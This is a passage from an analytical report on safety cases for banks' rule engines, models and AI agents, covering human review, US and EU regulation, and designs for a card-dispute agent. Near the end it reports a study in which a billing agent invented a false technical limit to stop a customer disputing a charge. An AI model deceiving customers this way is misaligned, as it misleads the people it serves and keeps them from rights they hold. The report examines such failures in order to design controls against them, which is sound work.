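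The researchers deliberately gave the professionals and the models the same facts about each borrower, so the experiment tested whether people judge those facts better than a model does. It did not test whether a loan officer can learn something the model lacks by phoning an applicant. The bankers also had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory model, because it predicted repayment more accurately than the fair one (92% against 85% on the researchers' data).

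Evidence from criminal courts is similarly mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, cites a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm. Analyses of the first randomised trial found no effect, and several studies found that people often override recommendations.

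Reviewers may not improve with practice. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on judges in Kentucky who initially adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their earlier habits. A bank that tests its reviewers only in the month after launch could miss such a change, so it should plant errors all year.

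### Where review helped

People sometimes catch a system's mistakes. The Parliament Magazine mentions British child welfare experts who corrected errors in algorithmic advice. Worledge and colleagues give more detailed evidence from a randomised experiment on the Los Angeles debt cases.

In one study, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then received 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half worked alone. The others used an assistant, built on GPT-4.1, that recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each legal requirement and linked its reasons to highlighted passages in the file. Assisted students were right on about 94% of requirements, compared with 88% for those working alone, and they were 26% faster.

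| Accuracy on one requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students with the assistant were more accurate than unassisted students or the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the researchers did not show that the advantage over the assistant was statistically significant. On the seventh, whether the amounts matched, they did slightly worse than the assistant alone. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unassisted students had avoided.

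The software's design probably helped. It extracts passages from the file, checks that they appear there, and then has the model write an explanation from them. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations increased over-reliance, while explanations that people could check against evidence reduced it. A bank could link every sentence in its agent's summary to the tool response behind it.

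Links help reviewers check what the agent found, but not notice what it never looked for. Both groups of students missed half of the six cases with a defective chain of ownership for the debt. The bank should therefore also show a list of required checks that ordinary code fills in from the tool logs, so that a missing sanctions search appears as a blank.

The students may also have had an easier job than court staff. They had a checklist and more time, and even those without the assistant rejected eight of the 11 cases with the most serious defects.

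### Before the action, afterwards or on appeal

A firm can have someone review a decision before it takes effect, check a random sample later, or wait for the affected person to appeal.

| Timing | Errors it can find | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Visible mistakes in the cases sent for review, in time to prevent harm | Mistakes in cases the system never sends, and patterns across cases |
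| Random sample afterwards | Common mistakes of every kind, including wrongful approvals | Rare mistakes |
| Appeal | Mistakes that depend on facts only the affected person knows | Mistakes in that person's favour, or against people who don't appeal |

Human review can stop an irreversible payment only if it happens before the payment is made. But if only payments with a fraud score of 0.75 or higher go to review, the reviewer never sees a fraudulent payment that scored 0.72. A reviewer also can't tell from one refused applicant whether the system refuses people from one district twice as often as people from others. In its example of a hiring system, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates checking the assessment of each applicant from checking whether the system works properly for whole groups.

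A large enough sample can reveal group patterns. If 2% of decisions contain a certain mistake, a random sample of 300 will almost certainly include at least one. If only one decision in 1,000 contains it, the chance falls to about 26%. The harm has already happened by the time anyone reviews the sample.

Appeals bring in new information, such as a payslip or the context of a joke, but only when people file them. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. A lender that relied on appeals there would not learn of most of its mistakes. It would also miss the loans it should have refused, because borrowers don't appeal against approvals.

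### Does every decision need a person?

In 2026, several financial officials questioned whether firms should keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each decision. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that Bank of England and FSB executives considered overall accountability more important. Participants at the Bank's February roundtables had also said that AI agents posed a challenge to this approach (Bank of England, 2026).

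Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in a June speech that relying on a person for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026, Reuters). In her next sentence, quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, she said that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be needed.

The example of the 200 alerts supports her point about volume. Reviewing decisions one at a time can also miss some dangers. Breeden warned that agents responding alike to the same trigger could amplify market swings, and an employee approving one bank's trade would see nothing unusual. The Bank is considering circuit breakers that could limit or stop trading across the market. Within a firm, a manager who answers for the whole process can change the threshold, the agent's tools or the number of staff, while a reviewer can change only the case under review. The FSB's draft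 says that firms and individuals remain accountable even if machines do most of the monitoring.

But naming an accountable manager doesn't by itself catch errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that high-level oversight covers many decisions but detects harm to individuals late. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) would leave the final decision on a loan to an officer who can consider exceptional circumstances, such as a recent job change or temporary hardship. The German research institute HIIG similarly considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit cases.

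This argument is strong where the officer can obtain facts that the model lacks. It is much weaker where she only rereads the same facts, as the bankers did in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that an employee who reviews a lender's uncertain cases may refuse someone the model would have approved, and that review makes discrimination worse if such refusals fall mainly on a protected group. A lender should therefore record the new fact behind each override and compare override rates between groups.

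The FSB's final guidance of October 2026 is compatible with both positions. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the guidance calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also dropped its draft advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

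With eight reviewers, the bank has 64 hours of review time a day. Suppose 40 of its 200 daily alerts involve large or irreversible payments. Reviewers could spend an hour on each before anything happens, which would take 40 hours. The remaining 24 hours would cover 72 randomly chosen alerts from the other 160, at 20 minutes each. The agent would decide those 160 alone, within limits that a gate enforces, and a named manager would answer for the results. The bank could then claim individual review for 40 alerts and a measured error rate for the rest, provided 20 minutes is long enough to find the planted errors.

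## What regulators require of rules, models and agents

The FSB advises financial regulators, who decide what to require of banks. Regulators and lawmakers classify decision systems by technique, purpose or possible harm, and none of these classifications corresponds to the four properties. If an American bank replaces its hybrid lending system with an agent, it can lose most of its old guarantees, and the new system can fall outside the main federal guidance on models.

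### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk. Model risk is the risk of financial harm from relying on models. Bankers call the guidance SR 26-2 or OCC Bulletin 2026-13.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaces both SR 11-7, the agencies' main guidance on models since 2011, and a 2021 statement about systems that look for money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws a handbook booklet and a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models. A safety case that cites any of the replaced or withdrawn documents as current needs new references.

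The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind its design or use, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance therefore covers the lender's hybrid system and a bank's fraud stream, but not the rule engine, the language model or the agent.

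Leaving rule engines out of the guidance makes some sense, because a bank can check every case and has no estimate to validate. But Robodebt's income averaging was also simple arithmetic. A bank that estimated applicants' income the same way could probably treat the calculation as outside the guidance, although a good model validator would have questioned it.

The boundary also depends on where the rules came from. Aparício and colleagues' search program switched fraud rules off and reordered them to improve results on past payments. The finished list is as easy to read and replay as a handwritten one, but it was designed partly using statistics, so a bank could hardly be sure that the exclusion still applies.

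#### What the agencies expect of a model

The agencies describe validation in three parts, and each runs into a difficulty that the lender's trees or the fraud stream has already raised.

| Part of validation | What the bank examines | Where it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Design, assumptions and choice of data | Nobody can read 100 trees as a whole |
| Outcomes analysis | Estimates against what later happened | Refused applicants have no repayment record |
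| Ongoing monitoring | Whether changes in customers, products or data have made the model worse | A fraud stream can fail between two reports |

For the first difficulty, the agencies accept measures of interpretability, or a comparison with other models, where studying the theory would be less practical. They let the bank decide how often to monitor. A bank could therefore review its fraud stream every quarter and still follow the guidance, although it would learn little about the weeks in between.

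The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and influential enough to get the model changed. It says much less about individual customers. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, so wrongly refusing a customer counts as model risk only if it costs the bank money. The documentation section covers continuity and the tracking of recommendations and exceptions, but it does not mention storing the inputs to each decision, which are needed to replay it.

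An agent may still use a model that the guidance covers. For example, the bank's fraud-alert agent can call a tool that calculates a risk score with an ordinary statistical model. The guidance doesn't cover the agent itself, which decides whether to request the score and how much weight to give it. But the agencies warn that a sound model carries high risk if a bank misapplies it, so a validator could reasonably ask how the agent uses the score.

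#### Guidance without penalties

The agencies say that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks with many complex models.

A footnote limits this freedom. The agencies can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages model risk so badly that its practices become unsafe. Under the OCC's similar rule on the use of guidance, which CustomsMobile reproduces, examiners may not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance. They may cite guidance as an example of sound practice, and they may criticise a specific practice that could harm customers or the bank's finances. For example, an examiner couldn't criticise a bank for skipping a validation step in SR 26-2, but could criticise it for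 not noticing that its fraud model had been failing for two months.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC addressed part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC takes the term "super intelligence" from an executive order of that autumn and applies it to the technologies that federal law already called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise" and "potential", so even a bank's simple classifier can count as super intelligence. In practice the framework mainly concerns generative AI and agents, since the April guidance still covers other models.

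It has 16 components, from permitted use and data governance to vendor risk and internal audit. They share the principle that a bank may need stronger controls where a failure or misuse would do more damage. A bank may classify its systems by their potential consequences, how much agency it has given them and how closely people oversee them. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

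The example is right about risk, and it covers a kind of software that the April guidance leaves out. The two systems also differ in the evidence a bank can offer for them. The bank can prove a limit on the rules-based agent's payments, but it can only test samples of the drafting model's work. A safety case therefore has to state both the consequences, which determine how much assurance the bank needs, and the architecture, which determines which arguments can provide it.

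*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists more factors that may affect a system's classification. They include whether the bank can reverse a decision, how well it can explain one, which permissions the system has and which other systems depend on it. For example, one version of the fraud-alert agent could recommend to an employee whether to dismiss or escalate an alert. Another version, with the same model and instructions, could also freeze accounts and release payments. The second version should rank higher because it can act alone and the bank may be unable to recover a released payment.

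#### Testing, records and people

The framework groups testing with documentation and auditability, vendor risk and internal audit. Together, these should provide evidence that a bank's controls still work. According to Morrison Foerster, the rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how important the model's use is. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Tests will usually miss such events, so a limit outside the model is stronger evidence that they will not happen than a longer test report.

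The OCC also recognises that agents break some assumptions of ordinary validation. Banks may adapt the scope and frequency of their checks to a system's non-determinism, its rate of change and its dependence on models that a supplier keeps updating. Before deployment, a bank may document what an agent is for, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, what it can do and when a person must review or suspend it. This document resembles the contract in Rhodes and Kang's design, but it doesn't stop the agent, so the bank still needs a gate that enforces it.

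Besides a human in the loop, the framework recognises a human "on the loop", who watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The bank that gave an hour each to 40 alerts and sampled 72 of the rest would have a person in the loop for the 40. Sampling alone would not put anyone on the loop for the others, because an employee who reads a case the next day can't intervene in it. The bank would also need someone who watches the agent as it works and can suspend it.

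Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) stresses that the framework does not create expectations for banks to assess themselves against it or to treat AI as a separate category of risk, or any other expectations for them. Anyone writing a safety case can use the framework to anticipate an examiner's questions, but can't cite it as a standard that the bank has met.

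### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is binding law that applies to banks, other lenders and payment firms. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A recital, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the text, excludes systems that only carry out rules defined entirely by people.

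The Act therefore covers the hybrid system's trees but not version 15 of the lender's rules. A points table is harder to classify, because people can read every line but an analyst has fitted the points to past loans. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 put some uses of logistic regression outside the Act's definition of an AI system. A lender should take legal advice before relying on those guidelines for a points table.

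Most of the Act's duties for decision systems apply only to "high-risk" uses, many of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of people, but not companies, or set their credit scores, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but not those that profile people, so few credit models could qualify for the exemption.

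Because the list classifies systems by purpose, the fraud stream is not subject to the high-risk duties, even though its decisions are harder to reconstruct than the lender's. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions still apply to it. The exception may not hold if a high fraud score lowers an applicant's credit score, because the fraud model is then helping to evaluate her creditworthiness. A lender that uses the score this way should assume that the high-risk duties apply. Content moderation is not on the list, and platforms' duties to explain removals come from the Digital Services Act.

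#### Logs under Article 12

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help the firm recognise dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The Act lists the minimum contents of the logs only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, so credit systems have no such list.

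A lender might log the time, score and outcome of each application and argue that this satisfies Article 12. Those entries would not be enough to replay a decision, especially one made by an agent. The safety case should therefore treat "the system keeps the logs the law requires" and "the lender can replay any decision" as separate claims.

Firms must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial services law requires. A lender that deleted its logs after six months would have none left to investigate when the applicant who scored 0.72 stopped paying a year later.

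#### Oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Under Article 26, the firm that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

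These duties cover much of what a reviewer needs to see the facts and be free to disagree. But the Act sets no minimum time per case and no rate at which reviewers must catch errors. A lender could install a clear screen, train its staff and give them full authority, then send each of them 200 cases a day. It could document every item in Article 14 and still have no evidence that review prevented any harm. Planted errors and timed reviews would supply that evidence, though the Act mentions neither.

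A stop button is also less effective for an agent than for a scoring model. Stopping a scoring model leaves applications waiting, but an agent stopped halfway through a case may have already made a payment without recording it, and stopping the agent does not bring the money back.

#### When the duties begin

The Act as adopted in 2024 set these high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III. A lender should take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act and record in its safety case which version it used.

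### Where each system falls

The table assumes that a national bank runs each system in America and that a similar firm runs it in the EU.

| System | April 2026 guidance | OCC examiner framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rule engine for loans | Outside | Relevant mainly if it can act alone | Outside |
| Hybrid lender with trees | Inside | Mostly leaves it to the April guidance | High-risk |
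| Fraud stream | Inside | Mostly leaves it to the April guidance | AI system, but not high-risk |
| Agent that grants loans | Outside, apart from any statistical model it calls | Inside, with high consequences | High-risk |
| Agent that investigates fraud alerts | Outside, apart from any statistical model it calls | Inside; more serious if it can move money | AI system, but probably not high-risk |

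When the American lender moves from a tree-based model to an agent, the validation guidance applies only to the models the agent calls, and the OCC's framework for examiners covers the rest. In the EU, the same lender keeps the same duties, but they become harder to meet because the logs have to record the sequence of steps the agent took and the reviewer has more to read. In both the US and the EU, the lender must explain a refusal whichever architecture it uses.

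If a bank reuses its lending agent for fraud alerts, the entries in the American columns change little, but the agent is no longer in the EU's high-risk category. A payment company that isn't a bank falls outside both American documents unless a bank is responsible for it as a supplier. Under the April guidance, that bank should validate and monitor the supplier's model even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

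### Why the agencies waited

The federal agencies said they left out generative AI and agents because both are new and changing fast. In April, they planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI before going further. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy CRA, still described that request as planned. The OCC (2026) also presented the April changes as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on the larger risks.

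Rapid change is a good reason for regulators not to write detailed technical rules. If a regulator had required in 2025 that every automated decision use temperature zero, a bank using the latest version of Anthropic's API could not have complied by late October 2026. Rapid change is a weaker reason for regulators to say nothing, because a principle such as "limit an agent's losses with a control that the agent can't change" would still apply to every model released since then.

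Despite the exclusion, banks must still manage the risks, as Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. Under the April footnote, banks are to choose suitable controls through their existing risk management. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations months before the OCC published its framework.

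According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group published its own examination questions and risk tiers in September. The questions a bank has to prepare for can therefore depend on whether it has a national or state charter.

### The critics' objections

The American Banker opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. The column notes that the old guidance gave each model a named owner and an independent validator. In a chain of agents, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so a mistake can pass through several departments before anyone takes responsibility for it. The column asks whether a bank could name the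 person accountable for each agent now running in its critical processes.

That question is more persuasive than the column's statistics. The column repeats a finding from the company Galileo AI that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours, but doesn't describe the system or the test. It also notes that Congress's auditors classed SR 11-7 as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law lets Congress overturn agency rules, so the classification doesn't show that banks had a legal duty to follow the guidance.

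The OCC's framework partly answers the column, because examiners can now ask who is accountable for an agent and how the bank tests it. But the OCC wrote it for examiners and set no minimum standard for banks. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less worried by the lack of new rules. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

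Some politicians want Congress or the agencies to go further. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general urged Congress in September to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of a bank, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Those policies matter for agents because neither American document sets an enforceable standard for agents. An examiner who finds a badly controlled agent therefore has to show that the bank broke a law or that its practice is unsafe, and with a higher bar for criticism, the examiner may have to wait for more evidence of harm.

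## Rewriting the safety case after a move to agents

A bank that replaces rules with an agent has to rewrite its safety case, even if no examiner asks to see it. Card disputes are a useful example because they combine simple rules, money, customers' stories and a legal deadline. Visa (2026) reports 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. Its new AI tools for card issuers mostly summarise documents and advise the employees who decide. Some banks are going further. PYMNTS's *BMO Turns to Agentic AI to Resolve Card Issues* (2026) describes an agent that helps the bank's clients with card transaction problems.

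### The old safety case

Suppose an American bank receives 2,000 disputes a day through an online form. Version 9 of its rule engine checks four things:

- received in time: yes, no (2 values)
- complaint: unauthorised, not delivered, charged twice, other (4)
- amount: up to $50, over $50 to $500, over $500 (3)
- already credited: yes, no (2)

That makes 48 cases. If a claim is in time and the bank hasn't already credited it, the engine credits amounts up to $50 for the first three complaints, and double charges up to $500. Those are four cases, and the other 44 go to an investigator. On a typical day the engine credits 800 claims and refers 1,200. At 15 minutes each, the referrals take 300 hours, which requires 50 investigators who each have six hours a day for casework. The investigators deny about 200 claims a day.

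The engine can credit a claim but can't deny one, because Regulation Z, reproduced in the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, lets a bank credit a claim without investigating it but requires a reasonable investigation before a denial. The customer has 60 days to complain after the first statement showing the charge. The bank then has two complete billing cycles, up to 90 days, to resolve the claim. After that it generally can't take a credit back, even if new evidence shows that the customer was wrong.

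The bank's safety case uses all six arguments.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The rules comply with Regulation Z | Inspection: lawyers have read every rule | Legal opinion on version 9 |
| The engine never denies a claim | Exhaustive checking: every case ends in "credit" or "refer" | List of all 48 outcomes |
| The bank can reconstruct any automatic decision | Replay: the stored answers and rule version give the same outcome | Nightly rerun of 200 decisions |
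| No automatic credit exceeds $500 | Limited actions: the ledger refuses larger credits from the engine's account | Account settings and refused test credits |
| The form passes on customers' answers correctly | Testing: errors were rare in a large sample | 3,000 forms with no errors, so fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| Investigators rarely deny valid claims | Human review: a trained person decides from the original documents | 300 denials reviewed again with no errors, so at most 1% |

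### Which arguments survive

The bank's managers first propose to replace the engine and the investigators with one agent. It would read the customer's story, collect records from the merchant and courier, credit or deny the claim, and write the letter. A prose policy would replace the 48 cases.

| Argument | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Weakened | Lawyers can read the policy but not how the model will apply "delivered as agreed" |
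| Exhaustive checking | Void | Nobody can list the cases, and the agent can deny claims |
| Replay | Weakened | The bank can replay stored responses, but its nightly rerun would call the model afresh |
| Limited actions | Intact for each credit | The ledger still refuses credits above $500 |
| Testing | Void | Tests of an online form don't show how well a model reads a story |
| Human review | Void | No investigator decides |

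The only argument that still holds rests on the ledger's limit, which protects the bank less than it used to. Under the old rules, most automatic credits were $50 or less. The agent could credit all 2,000 of a day's claims at up to $500 each without exceeding the limit, and the bank could lose $1 million a day.

The bank can keep much of the old safety case by leaving the rule engine in place for the 800 claims it already credits. The agent would then handle only the 1,200 that the engine refers. The bank can have the agent gather facts for fixed rules, follow a fixed sequence of steps, or choose its own steps behind a gate.

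### The agent gathers facts and rules decide

In this design, the agent reads the documents and answers a few narrow questions on a form. One might be "Did the goods reach the right address by the agreed date?", with the possible answers "yes", "no" and "unclear". Fixed rules then turn the answers into an outcome. The bank can again list every combination of answers and prove which outcome each one leads to, though it can't prove that the answers are right.

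In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested a related division of work, in which language models write rules from laws and contracts and a solver engine applies them. On rules with nested exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B", the engine matched the expected answer in all 225 scenarios. This is weak evidence because the expected answers came from the same formal rules. In a more informative outside test, on 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks, the engine was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models. The researchers work for the company that sells the engine and chose which nine LegalBench tasks to include.

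Their results also show why a bank might not want a supplier's model to apply the rules. Between March and April 2026, GPT-5.4's score on one set of insurance questions rose from 96.6% to 100% with the same prompt and no announced change of version. If the score had fallen instead, the bank would have had to rerun its tests to find out.

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes a system that drafts treatment plans from clinical guidelines. When a language model replaced the fixed rules that select the relevant scenario, agreement with the reference plans fell by 4.7 percentage points. Removing the code that calculates disease stage cut staging accuracy by 18.8 points but end-to-end agreement by only 1.3. A wrong fact doesn't always change the decision, so the bank should measure the accuracy of both.

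Checking the form's combinations of answers would miss two kinds of failure. First, the form may lack a necessary question. Late delivery is a billing error under Regulation Z, but if the form only has a question about whether a wedding dress arrived, a dress that came after the wedding would be treated as correctly delivered. Second, a question may be so broad that the model makes the decision by answering it. If the question is "Is the customer's story credible?", the rules only copy the model's verdict.

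The customer's writing style can also affect the decision. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used models to rewrite real financial complaints in 36 styles associated with age, place, education and social class, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites changed the facts. Two other models checked a sample and flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of it. But decisions still differed among rewrites that neither model had flagged.

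Differences between groups were much smaller, at most half a percentage point in the share receiving money. A bank that compared only group averages would have missed most of the instability. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style nearly removed GPT-4o-mini's education and class gaps, but it did not make individual decisions more stable. Priest's systems chose the remedy themselves, so decisions may change less often with an agent that only answers narrow questions. The bank can check this by rewording its own test stories.

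The bank gives up some of the agent's flexibility with this design. Somebody has to write the questions and rules, and unusual disputes still go to an investigator.

### The agent follows a fixed sequence

The bank could instead make the agent follow the same steps every time: read the claim, fetch the transaction, get the merchant's reply, check the delivery record, and decide. The model would still make the decision, but it couldn't skip the delivery record or search for something else.

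The clearest result for such a workflow comes from the four-lookup test in Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench*. Two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, compared internal and external financial records in 50 invented cases, and each model ran each case eight times. In 99 of the 100 sets of runs, all eight matched exactly. Khatchadourian excluded the other set because Qwen's output had formatting errors in all eight runs.

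In the same paper, agents that chose their own lookups repeated their full path far less often, but they used different models and worked on different cases. The fixed workflow may explain the difference, or its cases may have been easier to repeat. Gemma showed no variation, but it was tested on only fifty cases. By the rule of three, it could still vary in up to about 6% of similar cases.

*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) compared free and constrained agents on the same two tasks, with 100 runs for each combination. The agents calculated expected losses on 12 loans in one task and classified 10 contract clauses in the other. The figures show how many runs had a trace that exactly matched the most common one.

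| Task and model | Free agent | Fixed sequence | Fixed sequence and checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses, Qwen 2.5 7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract clauses, Qwen 2.5 7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loan losses, Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract clauses, Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The fixed sequence made both contract results worse, which makes sense given what varied between runs. In successful runs, even the free agents nearly always used the same tools and reached the same output. The differences were mostly in the wording of the model's written plan, such as "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another. The last version makes the model write its plan in a set format, checks the plan before any tool runs, and logs the standard form instead of the model's words. Most of the jump to 100% therefore reflects more uniform records, not safer actions. A bank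 should ask which part of the trace became more repeatable before it cites such a figure.

The checked plan used about 15% to 17% fewer tokens than the free agent. It also made Qwen 14% to 25% faster, but it made Gemma 41% to 47% slower. Both tasks had a single correct order of steps, which many disputes lack.

Limiting an agent doesn't have to make it less accurate. The trading-strategy system in *Reliable Before Profitable* restricts the model's information and tools at each stage. It completed 88 of 97 tasks, compared with 72 to 82 for the other systems tested. The comparison covers whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the limits.

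### The agent chooses freely behind a gate

An agent free to choose its own steps could follow up a merchant's claim that a neighbour took the parcel, even though no fixed sequence covered that case. The gate would limit each credit to $500 and total credits to $60,000 in any 24 hours. It could also block any denial letter unless the log already contained the merchant's reply and the delivery record.

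That last rule proves that the agent fetched the documents before denying the claim, but not that the investigation was reasonable. Regulation Z also forbids a bank from denying a claim automatically just because the customer didn't supply something the bank asked for, such as a sworn statement. A gate can confirm that other evidence is on file, but not that the agent relied on it.

The bank has to limit denials as carefully as credits. If the gate blocks only credits, an agent can still close the case by denying the claim after the gate blocks its credit. A blocked credit should therefore go to an investigator. The bank has weeks to decide, so it can tolerate the delay.

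An agent can also harm a customer before there is a dispute to decide. In one test conversation in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a customer who had received a refund asked to dispute the original charge. The billing agent, built on Kimi-K2.5, invented a technical limit, telling the customer that the system would automatically reject such a dispute. A gate on credits and denials would have had nothing to block. Customers therefore need a way to open a dispute without going through the agent.

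### What each design restores and costs

| Argument | Facts, then rules | Fixed sequence | Free choice behind a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Covers the rules but not the reading of documents | Covers the steps but not the decision | Covers only the gate |
| Exhaustive checking | Covers every combination of facts | Covers the order of steps | Covers the gate's limits |
| Replay | Exact for the rules, from stored responses for the facts | From stored responses, easy to compare | From stored responses, hard to compare |
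| Limited actions | Restored | Restored | Restored if every action passes the gate |
| Testing | Checks each fact against a document | Checks each step and the decision | Needs repeated runs of whole cases |
| Human review | Compares a few facts with their sources | Reads the same kinds of document each time | Reads a different path each time |

Computing costs are unlikely to settle the choice. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compared an agent with scripted software that produced the same healthcare reports with equivalent reliability. The agent cost $0.187 per report and the script $0.030. At those prices, 1,200 disputes a day would cost $224 with an agent or $36 with a script, and both sums are small compared with the cost of 300 hours of investigators' time. Reading the agent's traces would cost the bank far more than running the agent.

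A bank can also start with an agent that chooses its own steps, then turn the steps it repeats into code. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes this approach for handling incidents in Microsoft's cloud network. After eight months, fixed programs handled about 45% of runs, and the agent cost per incident had fallen by more than 70%. Malik puts reproducibility at roughly 50% for agents that choose their own steps, 90% for workflows with a few model steps and 100% for fixed programs. These figures are observations from one platform, not a controlled comparison. In *Compiled AI* (2026), a model writes the code once, before use. The paper estimates that, beyond about 17 transactions, this takes fewer tokens than calling the model every time.

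Malik's criteria for the last step, from partly fixed to fully fixed, include 50 successful runs and 99% consistency in the model's classifications. Fifty runs can't establish 99% consistency, since even a perfect record is compatible with a 6% disagreement rate. Microsoft can accept that risk because failures tend to show up quickly. When new device software changed the format of a command's output, the fixed program failed and the platform went back to the model. A dispute rule, however, can fail without anyone noticing. If a courier began to record parcels left in lockers as "delivered", the rule would count them as delivered to the customer's door.

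### Are the losses inherent?

Solozobov's April 2026 comparison gives the most explicit argument that they are. It lists six kinds of evidence that an investigator needs: the context of the decision, its logic, the boundary between outcomes, signs of the decision's quality, any override or referral, and timing with protection against tampering. An architecture's score is the fraction of these six kinds that it produces by construction, without extra logging or explanation software.

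| Architecture | Points | Score | Score with half points for partial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | 5 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Hybrid system | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Learned model with human review | 1 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Multi-agent system | 0 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

Giving half a point for each "partial" rating keeps the order the same but changes the gaps a lot. The gap between the learned model with a reviewer and the hybrid halves, because five of the learned model's six ratings are "partial" and get no credit under the stricter score. All 24 ratings are one author's judgements, and changing a single one can move a score by 0.17.

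The scores apply to fewer systems than the table suggests. Solozobov leaves out learned models that keep updating themselves, so a fraud stream with online learning could score lower than 0.17. The zero applies to systems in which one agent divides a goal among others, which may delegate further. It doesn't apply to tightly constrained agents with a known list of actions, including at least the first two designs for the dispute system. Under the same coding, the facts-then-rules design would probably get two points, for the boundary and for referrals. It might earn a third, for logic, if the bank ran an open model deterministically on its own computers.

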